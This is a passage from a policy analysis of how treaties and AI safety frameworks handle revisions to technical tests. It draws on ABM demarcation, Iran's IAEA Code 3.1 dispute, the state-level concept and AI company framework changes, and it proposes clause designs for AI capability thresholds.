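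In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic. By the 1990s China had a medium-range missile that could fly 3,500 kilometres, and after Iraq's Scud attacks in the 1991 Gulf War the United States wanted better defences against missiles of this general type. If 1,400 kilometres still marked the line between strategic and shorter-range missiles, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would restrict those defences too. The Clinton administration opened talks in 1993 to draw a new line, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*.

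| | First American proposal | Russian counterproposal | Agreement of September 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest target allowed in a test | 5 km per second | 3 km per second | 5 km per second |
| Longest-range target allowed | No limit | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| What puts an interceptor under the treaty | Ability that a test has demonstrated | Ability, even if no test has demonstrated it | Slower interceptors are exempt if they keep to the target limits; each country judges its own faster ones |
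| Speed of the interceptor | No limit | 3 km per second | No limit, but separate rules above 3 km per second |

Modern strategic missiles reach at least 7 kilometres per second, so the American line left a gap between the fastest permitted target and the weapons the treaty was about. Critics in the arms control community argued that this gap gave little protection, because an interceptor that works against a target at 5 kilometres per second doesn't suddenly fail at 5.1 and might still destroy many missiles at 7. AI testers have a similar problem, since a score is only a lower bound on ability. But under the American proposal, a country could deliberately keep the bound low by never testing against faster targets.

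The administration at first described the talks as an effort to "clarify" the treaty, and argued that clarification did not need Senate consent. Congress responded in a defence act for 1995 that no agreement to "substantively modify" the treaty would bind the United States without that consent. Lawmakers disagreed widely about what "substantive" meant, so they asked the administration to consult the Senate on the question.

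In 1996 the administration conceded that the emerging deal on slower interceptors was a substantive change. It then suggested that Congress had already approved the change, because another defence act had used the same figures of 5 kilometres per second and 3,500 kilometres. Many in Congress replied that these figures were only part of the deal. In March 1997, when the administration needed the Senate's approval for changes to a separate treaty on conventional forces in Europe, it agreed to submit the missile defence agreements as well. It had changed its position twice in four years, the second time more because of bargaining than because of any legal test.

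Opponents of the deal called it a substantive change, but for opposite reasons. The Heritage Foundation's *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run* argued that it would turn the ABM Treaty into an "Anti-Theater Ballistic Missile Treaty" restricting weapons the original had not. Some supporters of arms control thought it loosened the treaty. The 1972 text forbade giving any interceptor the ability to stop even one strategic missile, while the new agreement ruled out only defences that posed a "realistic threat" to the other side's nuclear force. A system that could stop 20 warheads out of several thousand would break the 1972 rule but probably satisfy the new one.

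Both complaints had some merit. The deal banned space-based interceptors for shorter-range defence but made it easier to build capable systems on land and at sea. The closest thing to a bridge study was the administration's review of its six main programmes, which found them all lawful under the new agreements. The review reassured people who wanted those programmes to continue, but Russia couldn't learn from it how many strategic missiles the systems could stop.

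A lawmaker's view of the classification could also depend on what a Senate vote would achieve. A companion agreement named Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as successors to the Soviet Union under the treaty. The administration said this left the treaty's limits unchanged, but many in Congress said it gave new states rights and obligations. Some who demanded a vote hoped to use it to attack the whole treaty. Others supported the treaty but wanted to protect the Senate's constitutional role.

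The five countries signed the agreements on 26 September 1997. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997), which covers faster interceptors, commits them to discuss any concerns about such systems as the technology develops. Some Russian observers took this to mean that Washington needed Moscow's agreement before deploying such a system, but the administration denied this. Russia ratified the agreements in May 2000, but according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, no administration sent them to the Senate. The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, so the agreements never took effect.

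### Iran and the deadline for design information

In the missile defence talks, officials on one side played down a change before anyone had adopted it. Iran, by contrast, first accepted a change as a technical matter, then decided four years later that it had needed parliament's approval.

Iran's parliament ratified the country's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which took effect in 1974. The agreement requires Iran to give the agency design information about a new nuclear facility "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives. The exact deadline is in Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, a more detailed document that the agency and the government agree on between themselves. The 1976 version of the code normally required the information 180 days before the material arrived. This left inspectors too little time to prepare, so in 1992 the IAEA's Board changed the code to require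 the information as soon as a government decides to build.

Iran agreed to the modified code by letter in February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. On 29 March 2007 it told the IAEA that it had "suspended" the modified code, which it had accepted but which was "not yet ratified by the parliament". *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2007) gives the agency's reply that, under Article 39 of the safeguards agreement, neither side can change the Subsidiary Arrangements alone, and that the agreement has no procedure for suspending them.

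The strongest evidence against Iran's argument is how Iran had treated earlier changes. Acton (2009) pointed out in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* that Iran had never asked parliament to ratify the original arrangements, or the changes it regularly made to them as the Natanz plant grew. On 22 March 2007, a week before the letter, Iran had accepted a new inspection plan for Natanz that included unannounced visits.

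Iran also gave different reasons at different times. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran* quotes a government spokesman who announced the suspension just after the Security Council imposed new sanctions and said it would last until the Council returned Iran's case to the IAEA. If the missing ratification had been the real obstacle, returning the case would not have removed it. Iran again blamed the Council's resolutions in the IAEA's *Communication Dated 5 March 2014 Received from the Permanent Mission* (2014). Ten years later, Iran called the modified code a voluntary measure that it had stopped after the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal.

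The legal scholar Dan Joyner suggested a better argument for Iran's position, that Subsidiary Arrangements may not be legally binding. If so, Iran could abandon the new deadline without a vote in parliament. Persbo (2010), in *Acton vs Joyner*, leaned toward seeing them as binding, because the safeguards agreement would mean little without them and expressly lets the two sides change them without amending the agreement itself. That provision also answers Iran's point about ratification, because when parliament approved the agreement, it also approved a procedure for changing the details without another vote.

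However, the quicker procedure had a drawback for the agency. In the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), the agency's lawyer told the Board that Iran was violating the Subsidiary Arrangements, but that it was "difficult to conclude" that using the old deadline by itself breached the safeguards agreement. "As early as possible" is a broad phrase, and for some 22 years the agency had accepted that the 180-day rule satisfied it. A state that breaks a rule adopted as a technical detail may therefore face a less serious charge than one that breaks the treaty.

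The deadline mattered in September 2009, when Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, near Qom. President Ahmadinejad called the plant "perfectly legal". The old code would have let Iran keep a plant secret until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, but the modified code required Iran to report it before starting to build. Acton concluded that the suspension was invalid, so Iran had broken its obligations even if it decided to build after March 2007.

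The dispute has now lasted nearly 20 years. On 10 June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution that calls modified Code 3.1 a "legal obligation", according to IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). In September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, but ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) says it did so because Iran had failed to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Code 3.1 remained a secondary complaint, and Iran still does not apply it.

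### Russia and the state-level concept

Iran had at least agreed to a specific text, whereas member states had no new clause to accept or reject when the IAEA changed how it planned its inspections.

Inspectors traditionally applied much the same criteria to every facility of a given type. Under the state-level concept, the agency considers a country's nuclear activities as a whole and concentrates on the ways it could obtain material for a weapon. Two countries with similar reactors might therefore receive different inspections. The agency had used several names for its reforms, and the Carnegie Endowment (2014) reports that some governments couldn't tell whether "information-driven safeguards", "integrated safeguards" and the "state-level concept" were the same thing. They also asked which countries the new approach would cover, and whether the agency was using its investigation of Iran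 as a trial run.

From 2012, Russia led the questioning at Board meetings. That year the General Conference, which includes all members, asked for a report on the concept. The resulting report, IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), recommended only that the Board "take note" of it. Members raised so many questions that the agency held another year of consultations and wrote a longer document, *Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2014). In it, the agency maintained that it was developing the concept within its existing legal framework.

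Russia's complaint was about who should decide. Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov*, accepted that by approving a safeguards agreement, the Board authorises the Director General to carry it out. But he argued that member states, acting through the Board and the General Conference, could still set the "core parameters", and that this became especially important once safeguards were "tailor-made for each State".

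The agency had a good case on its legal powers. An inspectorate that may visit 50 sites has to decide which to visit most often, and using what it knows about each country is better than spreading visits evenly. Russia's objection was strongest on equal treatment. Under uniform criteria, a government can predict how inspectors will treat it and check that they treat its rivals the same way. It has to trust the agency's judgement if the approach is tailored, even though its obligations on paper are the same.

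An AI committee could create the same problem by letting testers choose between one and ten attempts per task according to how risky they considered each developer. Two identical copies of the opening model, submitted by different companies, could then score 48% and 64%. Only one would be in breach, though both would have complied before the revision. The committee could truthfully say that the pass mark, the tasks and its access to models hadn't changed.

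The Board eventually took note of the second document. In diplomatic usage, "taking note" means neither approval nor disapproval, so the agency could carry on and Russia could still say that states had never endorsed the concept. Some governments tried to get firmer terms. According to the IAEA (2014) record, delegates at the General Conference in September 2014 debated what the safeguards resolution should set as the primary basis for the agency's conclusions, and Brazil proposed another paragraph based on the new document. States can use an annual resolution to limit a method they never formally approved, but only after the agency has begun using it.

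### How AI companies revise their own frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks are the closest existing equivalent to a treaty's testing protocol, but each company writes the limit, runs the test and approves its own revisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Unless a company publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible adaptation from a retreat. Vague limits make this harder, because nobody can tell whether a company has moved a limit that it never stated clearly. All 12 companies in the review scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

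OpenAI changed an elicitation rule in April 2025, when it replaced the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework. The old version committed the company to testing models it had fine-tuned for each type of misuse. The new version matches the testing to the access an attacker would have, and gives the release of a model's weights as an example of when to fine-tune. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company had left this revision out of its list of changes.

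The new rule is defensible, because an attacker who can't train the model is a different reference actor from one who can. OpenAI also followed it that August, when it fine-tuned gpt-oss before releasing the weights. But OpenAI let customers fine-tune some of its other models through its own servers, so keeping the weights private did not always prevent training. Leaving the change off the list made it less likely that anyone would raise this objection.

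The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks, and OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and its rules for model behaviour. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Critics could argue about both decisions because the companies had announced them. Google DeepMind also said it had "sharpened" the definitions of its thresholds, which could mean it had made them stricter, looser or just clearer. The manipulation threshold depends on harm at a "severe" scale, the kind of wording the reviewers criticised for having no measurable meaning.

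Critics of Anthropic's May 2025 revision objected mainly to its timing. The company's policy required a set of protections called ASL-3 for models that could significantly help someone build chemical or biological weapons. On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the security part of the standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to systems that process model weights. On 22 May, it announced it was applying ASL-3 to a new model, Claude Opus 4.

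Anthropic described the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that the company had weakened the requirement at the last minute so that it could comply, and that outsiders didn't know how many employees had the kind of access the change covered. Anthropic's description was fair if only a handful did, but if half the staff did, the company had removed a large group of potential thieves from its threat model a week before it had to show that it could stop them.

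In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its threshold for automating AI research. The model had saturated most of the automated tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether three months of better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher. At first, 11 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model was already good enough. Anthropic went back to the other five and, after they clarified their answers, reported that none of the 16 believed the threshold had been reached.

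The company contacted those five because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with their view that the model could replace a researcher. But some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question, and nobody asked them to reconsider. Checking only the positive answers could lower the count but not raise it. The survey also included a broader range of staff than earlier surveys, which had focused on the model's heaviest users, so even the first answers weren't directly comparable with those from earlier surveys.

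Later that month Anthropic published version 3 of its policy, which dropped its unconditional commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping while its competitors carried on. Chris Painter of METR worried that, without sharp thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. This change was much larger than the one in May 2025, but easier to classify because the company did not present it as a technical update.

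Some of these revisions now have legal consequences. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that makes a "material" change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer makes the first judgement about what is material, so it may not explain a change it considers minor.

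### Warning signs that a state can check

A government that receives a revised AI testing protocol can look for signs of similar problems. Most of these signs also have innocent explanations, so the government should ask for the relevant records before accusing anyone.

| Warning sign | What to request | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No bridge study | Old and new scores for the same models | The revision only repairs an obvious fault |
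| A revision just before a pending finding | The date work on it began, and the models then under test | Testing a new model exposed a fault in the old protocol |
| A new pass mark, confidence level or scoring rule in a "methods" update | A line-by-line comparison of the two versions | The committee reissued the whole document at once |
| A change missing from the official summary | The same comparison, with a reason for each change | The drafters thought it trivial |
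| A check applied only to passes or only to failures | Records of every result that testers reviewed | Only those results looked inconsistent |
| Different effort for different developers | The settings used for each model | Some models need different software to perform well |
| An official reason that keeps changing | Earlier letters and meeting records | Circumstances changed |

The line-by-line comparison should come first because it takes the least work of the checks. A missing bridge study matters most when the revision adds effort. If the committee says a bridge study would take too long, a government can ask for results on only the two or three models nearest the pass mark.

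Suspicious timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a committee issues ten findings a year, spread at random. The chance that a revision falls within the 30 days before at least one of them is

1 − (335/365)¹⁰ ≈ 58%.

With one finding a year, the chance would be only about 8%. A busy committee will therefore often revise its protocol shortly before some finding, whatever its motives. The timing becomes much more suspicious if the revision also changes the result for the model under examination, especially if it affects few other models. A government can check whether the result changed by asking for that model's score under both protocols.

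### How to contest a revision

An objection is most persuasive when it comes early. A government that questions the classification before it knows how its own companies' models will score can't easily be accused of protecting them. Iran objected four years after accepting the modified code and in the same week as new sanctions, so few governments believed it was defending its parliament. Under a treaty that treats silence as approval, a late objection may also have no legal effect.

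The objection should identify the particular change and explain why it needs a different approval route. If someone objects only that "the revision is political," the committee has little to answer. It can test a factual claim such as "Moving from one attempt to ten assumes an attacker who can retry without alerting the target, and the annex describes one who can't."

If the committee refuses, the next step is to ask the treaty's members to decide and to insist on a vote, because a decision to "take note" would let the committee go ahead while leaving the legal question open. Members who can't block a method may still be able to attach conditions, such as a limit on attempts or a requirement to use the same settings for every developer.

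A court or tribunal can settle whether a committee had the power to make a revision. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets a state take most disputes about its meaning to arbitration. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its main bodies ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, with the UN General Assembly's permission. Either process would be too slow for a model that a developer plans to release next month, so a government that objects to the revision also has to decide what to do in the meantime. It can apply the new protocol under protest, which costs its company sales but preserves its objection. If it suspends the protocol on its own authority, as Iran did, other states may treat that as a violation even if its complaint was sound.

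The government can also wait and contest the first finding made under the new protocol. In a dispute over facts, it helps to have an actual model and its scores to argue about. Under a reference-actor clause, the government could run a trial with people who match that actor, though their results would be irrelevant under a score clause.

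## Treaty clauses that settle the question in advance

States have less to argue about if the treaty specifies what happens when its test changes. Drafters in other fields have written such clauses for decades, because climate science and accounting rules change while agreements that depend on them are in force. The main options would give very different results for the ten models in the bridge study. Two of those models were in breach before the revision, and six are over 50% after it.

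| Clause | Models in breach after the revision | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| New methods apply only to later limits | 2 | States choose the next limit knowing the new scores |
| Any member can ask to keep the old test | 2, if one asks | Members negotiate |
| The treaty names a dated edition of the test | 2 | States decide whether to adopt the new edition |
| The treaty names the test without a date | 6 | The new test already applies |
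| The testers' effort has a stated ceiling | 6 if the new methods fit under it, otherwise 2 | Members may dispute what the methods cost |
| A revision that moves more than one model needs a vote | 2 | 6 if the members approve |
| The pass mark converts automatically | 3 | States can still decide to return to 50% |
| The ban stays on the old test, with a warning level below it | 2, with 4 under warning | States decide whether to extend the ban |

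### Freezing the method until the next limit

The *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) set limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. To compare gases, governments multiply the emissions of each by its global warming potential, the warming a tonne causes relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. The protocol requires members to regularly review these values and the methods for estimating emissions. But under Articles 5(2) and 5(3), a revision applies only to limits that members adopt after it.

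In 1995 scientists put methane's warming potential at 21, and by 2007 they had raised it to 25. Suppose a country has a limit of 120 million tonnes a year and emits 98 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and one million of methane. Its total is 119 million with the old value and 123 million with the new one, so without the freeze it would have exceeded its limit even though its emissions had not changed. The limits for 2013 to 2020 used the value of 25, and governments knew this when they accepted them.

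Anyone can still publish better estimates during the freeze, but it protects new emitters as well as existing ones. With the same kind of freeze in an AI treaty, a model released on the last day of the period would still face the old test, whereas the American appliance rule exempts only products already in use.

The main drawback is that the old method stays in force until states agree on new limits. Kyoto's members had to start considering the next limits at least seven years before the first ones expired, but they adopted them only weeks before, in December 2012. The amendment took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day it covered. An AI treaty would need much shorter periods, perhaps a year, and a rule for what happens if members miss the deadline.

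### Loan agreements and new accounting rules

Banks often require a borrower to keep its debt below some multiple of its earnings. Suppose the limit is 3.5 and a company has debts of $320 million and earnings of $100 million, a ratio of 3.2. In 2019 a new American accounting rule made listed companies report most long-term leases as liabilities. If the company also has $60 million of leases that now count as debt, its ratio rises to 3.8 and it breaks the limit without borrowing any more money.

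Loan contracts usually deal with changes to accounting rules in one of three ways. A frozen clause keeps the rules from the day of signing, while a floating clause adopts every change. A frozen-on-request clause adopts changes unless the borrower or the lenders ask to keep the old rules. *The Treatment of Accounting Changes in Covenants and Debt Contracting Efficiency* (Zhu, 2020) classified 18,923 American loan contracts and found that the share with frozen-on-request clauses rose from 7.4% in 1996 to 66.5% in 2017. The 1996 figure comes from only 28 contracts, but *Contracting on GAAP Changes* (Christensen and Nikolaev, 2017) also found a significant trend towards excluding accounting changes in 16,655 credit agreements from 1994 to 2012.

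Many lenders also kept the lease rule out of their contracts. *Lenders' Liability Recognition Preference* (Li, Sun and Tseng, 2023) reports that lenders declined to adopt it in 40% of 7,058 debt contracts from 2014 to 2020. Others avoided the problem by writing their own definition of debt. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Gordon, Wang and Zhao) reports that more than 90% of the loan contracts studied left out the kind of lease that the new rule had moved onto the balance sheet.

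Under a 2016 credit agreement of Abbott Laboratories, which Zhu reproduces, either side can ask to adjust the limit, and both must then negotiate in good faith to "preserve the original intent". Until they agree, the old accounting rules apply, and the borrower, which has the most to lose from the change, must produce a small bridge study showing its ratios under both sets of rules.

In the 2020 paper, Zhu found that loans with these clauses had fewer false alarms, where a healthy borrower breaks a limit, and fewer missed warnings, where a weakening borrower stays within it. The published version, *Treatment of Accounting Changes and Covenant Violation Errors* (Zhu, 2024), reports the same two results. However, the 2020 paper found no significant reduction in false alarms during the financial crisis, or when borrower and lender wanted opposite things. It also assumes that borrowers will reject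 a more accurate rule if it makes their limit harder to meet.

The AI revision would probably fall into that last category. The government whose developer has the 48% model would ask for a freeze as soon as it saw the score of 64%, however accurate the new test was. A treaty that borrowed this device should therefore make each freeze expire, say after six months, unless the members vote to extend it.

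The treaty should also require developers to share what they know about the test's errors. *A Theory of Covenant Accounting Adjustment* (Gao, Jiang and Lu, 2026) models a borrower whose manager can privately work out where accounting rules give a false alarm or too favourable a picture. An AI developer may know its model equally well, but it gains nothing by reporting that a test was too easy.

### Dated and undated references

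A treaty can name one edition of its test, such as "Protocol B of 1 March 2027", or just "Protocol B". The second form works like what Electropedia (2013) calls an *undated reference* in technical standards, so later revisions apply without any change to the text that refers to them. A dated reference lets states control each change, but they have to act every time the test improves. They avoid that work with an undated reference, but whoever revises the test then controls the changes.

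The UN's shipping agency, the IMO, uses two intermediate arrangements. Under its drafting rules (IMO, 2001), a treaty that makes a technical code binding should name the code and state that later changes must go through the treaty's own amendment procedure. The *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2026) follow this pattern, referring to a code for ships carrying offshore workers "as may be amended, provided that such amendments are adopted" in the required way. The reference therefore covers changes to the code only after governments have had a say in them.

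Standards for equipment such as navigation instruments go in footnotes, which are not part of the treaty and can be updated by IMO staff. Governments must still keep their national standards at least equivalent to those in the footnotes. If an AI treaty listed its elicitation methods in footnotes, an update could raise a state's duty from one attempt per task to ten, even though the methods were officially not binding. The IMO's rules make such changes less surprising. A revised standard should normally take effect at least six months after adoption, and it should specify whether it applies to existing ships or only new ones.

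In the EU's voluntary code for developers of advanced AI models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), companies recognise that they will often need to adopt "at least the state of the art". The code doesn't tie testing to a particular edition, so the standard rises whenever somebody publishes a better method. That suits a company looking for risks in its own model, but under a treaty with a pass mark, a model could be in breach as soon as a new research paper came out.

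### A ceiling on the testers' effort

The EU code also requires companies to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches the capabilities of people who might misuse the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). These requirements conflict if the best method costs $1 million and the likely attacker has only $100,000. A treaty should state which requirement takes precedence.

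If the attacker's budget takes precedence, it sets a ceiling on test methods. States agree once to the reference actor in Annex A, and the technical body can then use any new method that this actor could afford. The ten attempts per task in the opening case would fit under a $100,000 ceiling, as long as the actor could also retry unnoticed.

A ceiling in dollars becomes less strict over time, though. If the price of computing halves every year, the same $100,000 buys 32 times as much after five years. At four points per doubling, those five doublings would take a model from 48% to 68% without any revision. A ceiling in tokens would avoid this, but it would gradually stop representing what a criminal with $100,000 could do. Dollars are probably the better choice, with members required to confirm or change the sum every year or two.

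### A cap on what the experts may change

Treaties on shipowners' liability let members raise the maximum compensation for an accident without ratification, but only up to a point. The *Protocol of 1996 to amend the convention on limitation of liability* (1996) sets three conditions:

- members must wait five years between increases;
- no limit may exceed the original plus 6% a year, compounded; and
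- no limit may exceed three times the original.

The yearly rate allows the limits to rise by about 34% after five years and to reach the threefold maximum after nearly 19. When members used the procedure in 2012, they raised the limits by 51%, far less than the cap allowed. Another maritime liability treaty sets the same three conditions in Article 23, *Amendment of limits*. A parliament could calculate the worst case before voting to ratify either treaty, but it cannot do so when it gives experts an open power to update a test.

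These treaties can cap a change directly because the change is a sum of money. The size of a change to an AI test isn't obvious until someone runs the revised test, so the cap would have to use the bridge study. For example, the technical body could adopt a revision by itself if no more than one model in ten changed status, and would refer anything larger to the states. A cap of zero would be too strict, since the model in the opening example had about a 30% chance of crossing the line if testers just repeated the old test.

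A committee could get around this cap by splitting one revision into four, each moving a single model. The maritime treaties prevent this by measuring every increase from the original limit. An AI treaty could likewise compare each new version of the test with the last version approved by states.

The count would also miss a much harsher test adopted when no model scored near the pass mark. A second trigger would help, such as sending any revision to the states if it raises the average score by more than five points. The revision in the ten-model example raises the average by 13.5 points, so either trigger would send it to the states.

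### Automatic conversion and a warning level

A treaty could instead adjust the pass mark by formula whenever the test changes, as American law does for refrigerators. In the ten-model example, the American method would raise the pass mark to 63.5%. Fixing the formula in advance stops anyone from choosing one after seeing the results, but a model with a danger the old test missed stays lawful until states act.

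A two-level line deals with that danger more directly. States fix the prohibition at 50% on a dated edition of the test, and the technical body controls a lower warning level. Crossing only the warning level isn't a breach, but the model's developer has to take precautions, such as reporting the result and keeping the weights private. The EU code has a related requirement that companies sort risks into tiers "with built-in safety margins" before they go ahead with a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

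The technical body can set the warning at a lower score on the old test or at the same score on a newer one. In the ten-model example, a warning at 40% on the old test would have caught all four models that later crossed 50%, which had scored 41%, 44%, 46% and 48%. But choosing that margin in advance would have meant guessing how much the new methods would add to the scores, which using the newer test avoids.

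Deciding what a warning should require is difficult. Developers will ignore one that requires nothing of them, while one that stops them from selling the model is effectively a ban. The treaty itself should therefore list the precautions a warning requires, so that the technical body decides only which models get one.

### When a frozen test goes stale

Critics of freezes and dated references argue that models and attack methods keep improving while the test stays the same. Governments want to prevent attacks on banks, and they use the test score as a proxy because they can't measure that danger directly. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how a proxy in a rule can stop serving the rule's purpose, so that the rule covers too little or too much. If criminals get better tools, a model that scores 48% on the frozen test may become dangerous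 while remaining lawful. If banks fix the flaws that the tasks exploit, a model that scores 55% may be fairly harmless but still banned.

American export controls on supercomputers went wrong in this way. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon caught up, and officials raised the threshold six times, reaching 85,000 million in 2000. By then no threshold for a single machine could work, because buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept the measure until 2006.

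Officials had updated the number often, but what they were measuring no longer mattered. An AI test that runs a single copy of a model could fail for the same reason if attackers began using hundreds of copies together. Changing the pass mark would not fix that, so a review has to consider what the test measures as well as where the pass mark is set.

Defenders of a freeze can reply that it applies only to findings of breach. Testers can publish scores from better methods immediately, and any government can restrict its own companies based on them. A freeze can also have an expiry date, after which the new test applies unless members vote to keep the old one. This would be hard on a government that had just won a vote against the new test, but it stops states from keeping an old test by doing nothing. For a sudden discovery, drafters could add an emergency power to the treaty, like the 30-day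 one in MIRI's draft.

The Institute for Law & AI recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule periodically and updating it quickly. It acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. Quick updating also raises the original question of who may approve the update. These remedies are worth having, but a treaty would still need rules on consent.

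### An illustrative clause

The following article combines several of these devices. It is an illustration only and does not come from any existing draft.

> 1. No party shall allow the release of a model that scores 50% or more under the binding edition of Protocol B. The first binding edition is that of 1 March 2027.
> 2. The purpose of this limit is to prevent the release of models that the actor in Annex A could use to carry out a serious cyberattack. Testers shall not use more money, time or attempts than that actor could.
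> 3. The technical body may publish a new edition at any time, with scores for the same models under both editions. It may not change the 50% limit or the actor.
> 4. A new edition becomes binding after 60 days if, compared with the last edition that members approved, it changes the status of no more than one model in ten and moves the average score by no more than five points. Any other edition becomes binding only if two-thirds of the members voting approve it. Members shall vote within 90 days.
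> 5. Until the new edition becomes binding, or for one year if members reject it, a model that scores 50% or more only under that edition is under warning. Its developer shall report it and keep its weights private.
> 6. For models already released, a newly binding edition takes effect after 180 days. It does not apply to models whose weights are already public.
> 7. Members shall review each year whether Protocol B still serves the purpose in paragraph 2.

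In the opening case, the developer lawfully releases its model with a score of 48% under the 2027 edition. A year later the technical body publishes an edition that allows ten attempts per task, and the model scores 64%, which puts it under warning but not in breach. The bridge study shows that four models in ten have changed status, so the members have to vote.

If two-thirds vote in favour, the new edition becomes binding and the developer has 180 days to withdraw the model. Otherwise the model stays lawful and the warning lasts a year. If the revision had only repaired a scoring program and moved one model from 49% to 51%, it would have become binding without a vote after 60 days.

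The clause is much less effective if the developer published the weights on the first day. The weights can't be recalled after a warning, and paragraph 6 leaves the model lawful while the treaty bans later ones that are no more capable. A drafter could reduce this risk by setting a lower pass mark, such as 40%, for models whose weights the developer plans to publish. That would have kept the opening model's weights private, but it would also have restricted some open models that never turned out to be dangerous.

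Paragraph 2 also leaves open the factual dispute over retries. If the actor in Annex A would get only one try before the target noticed, the technical body had no power to allow ten.
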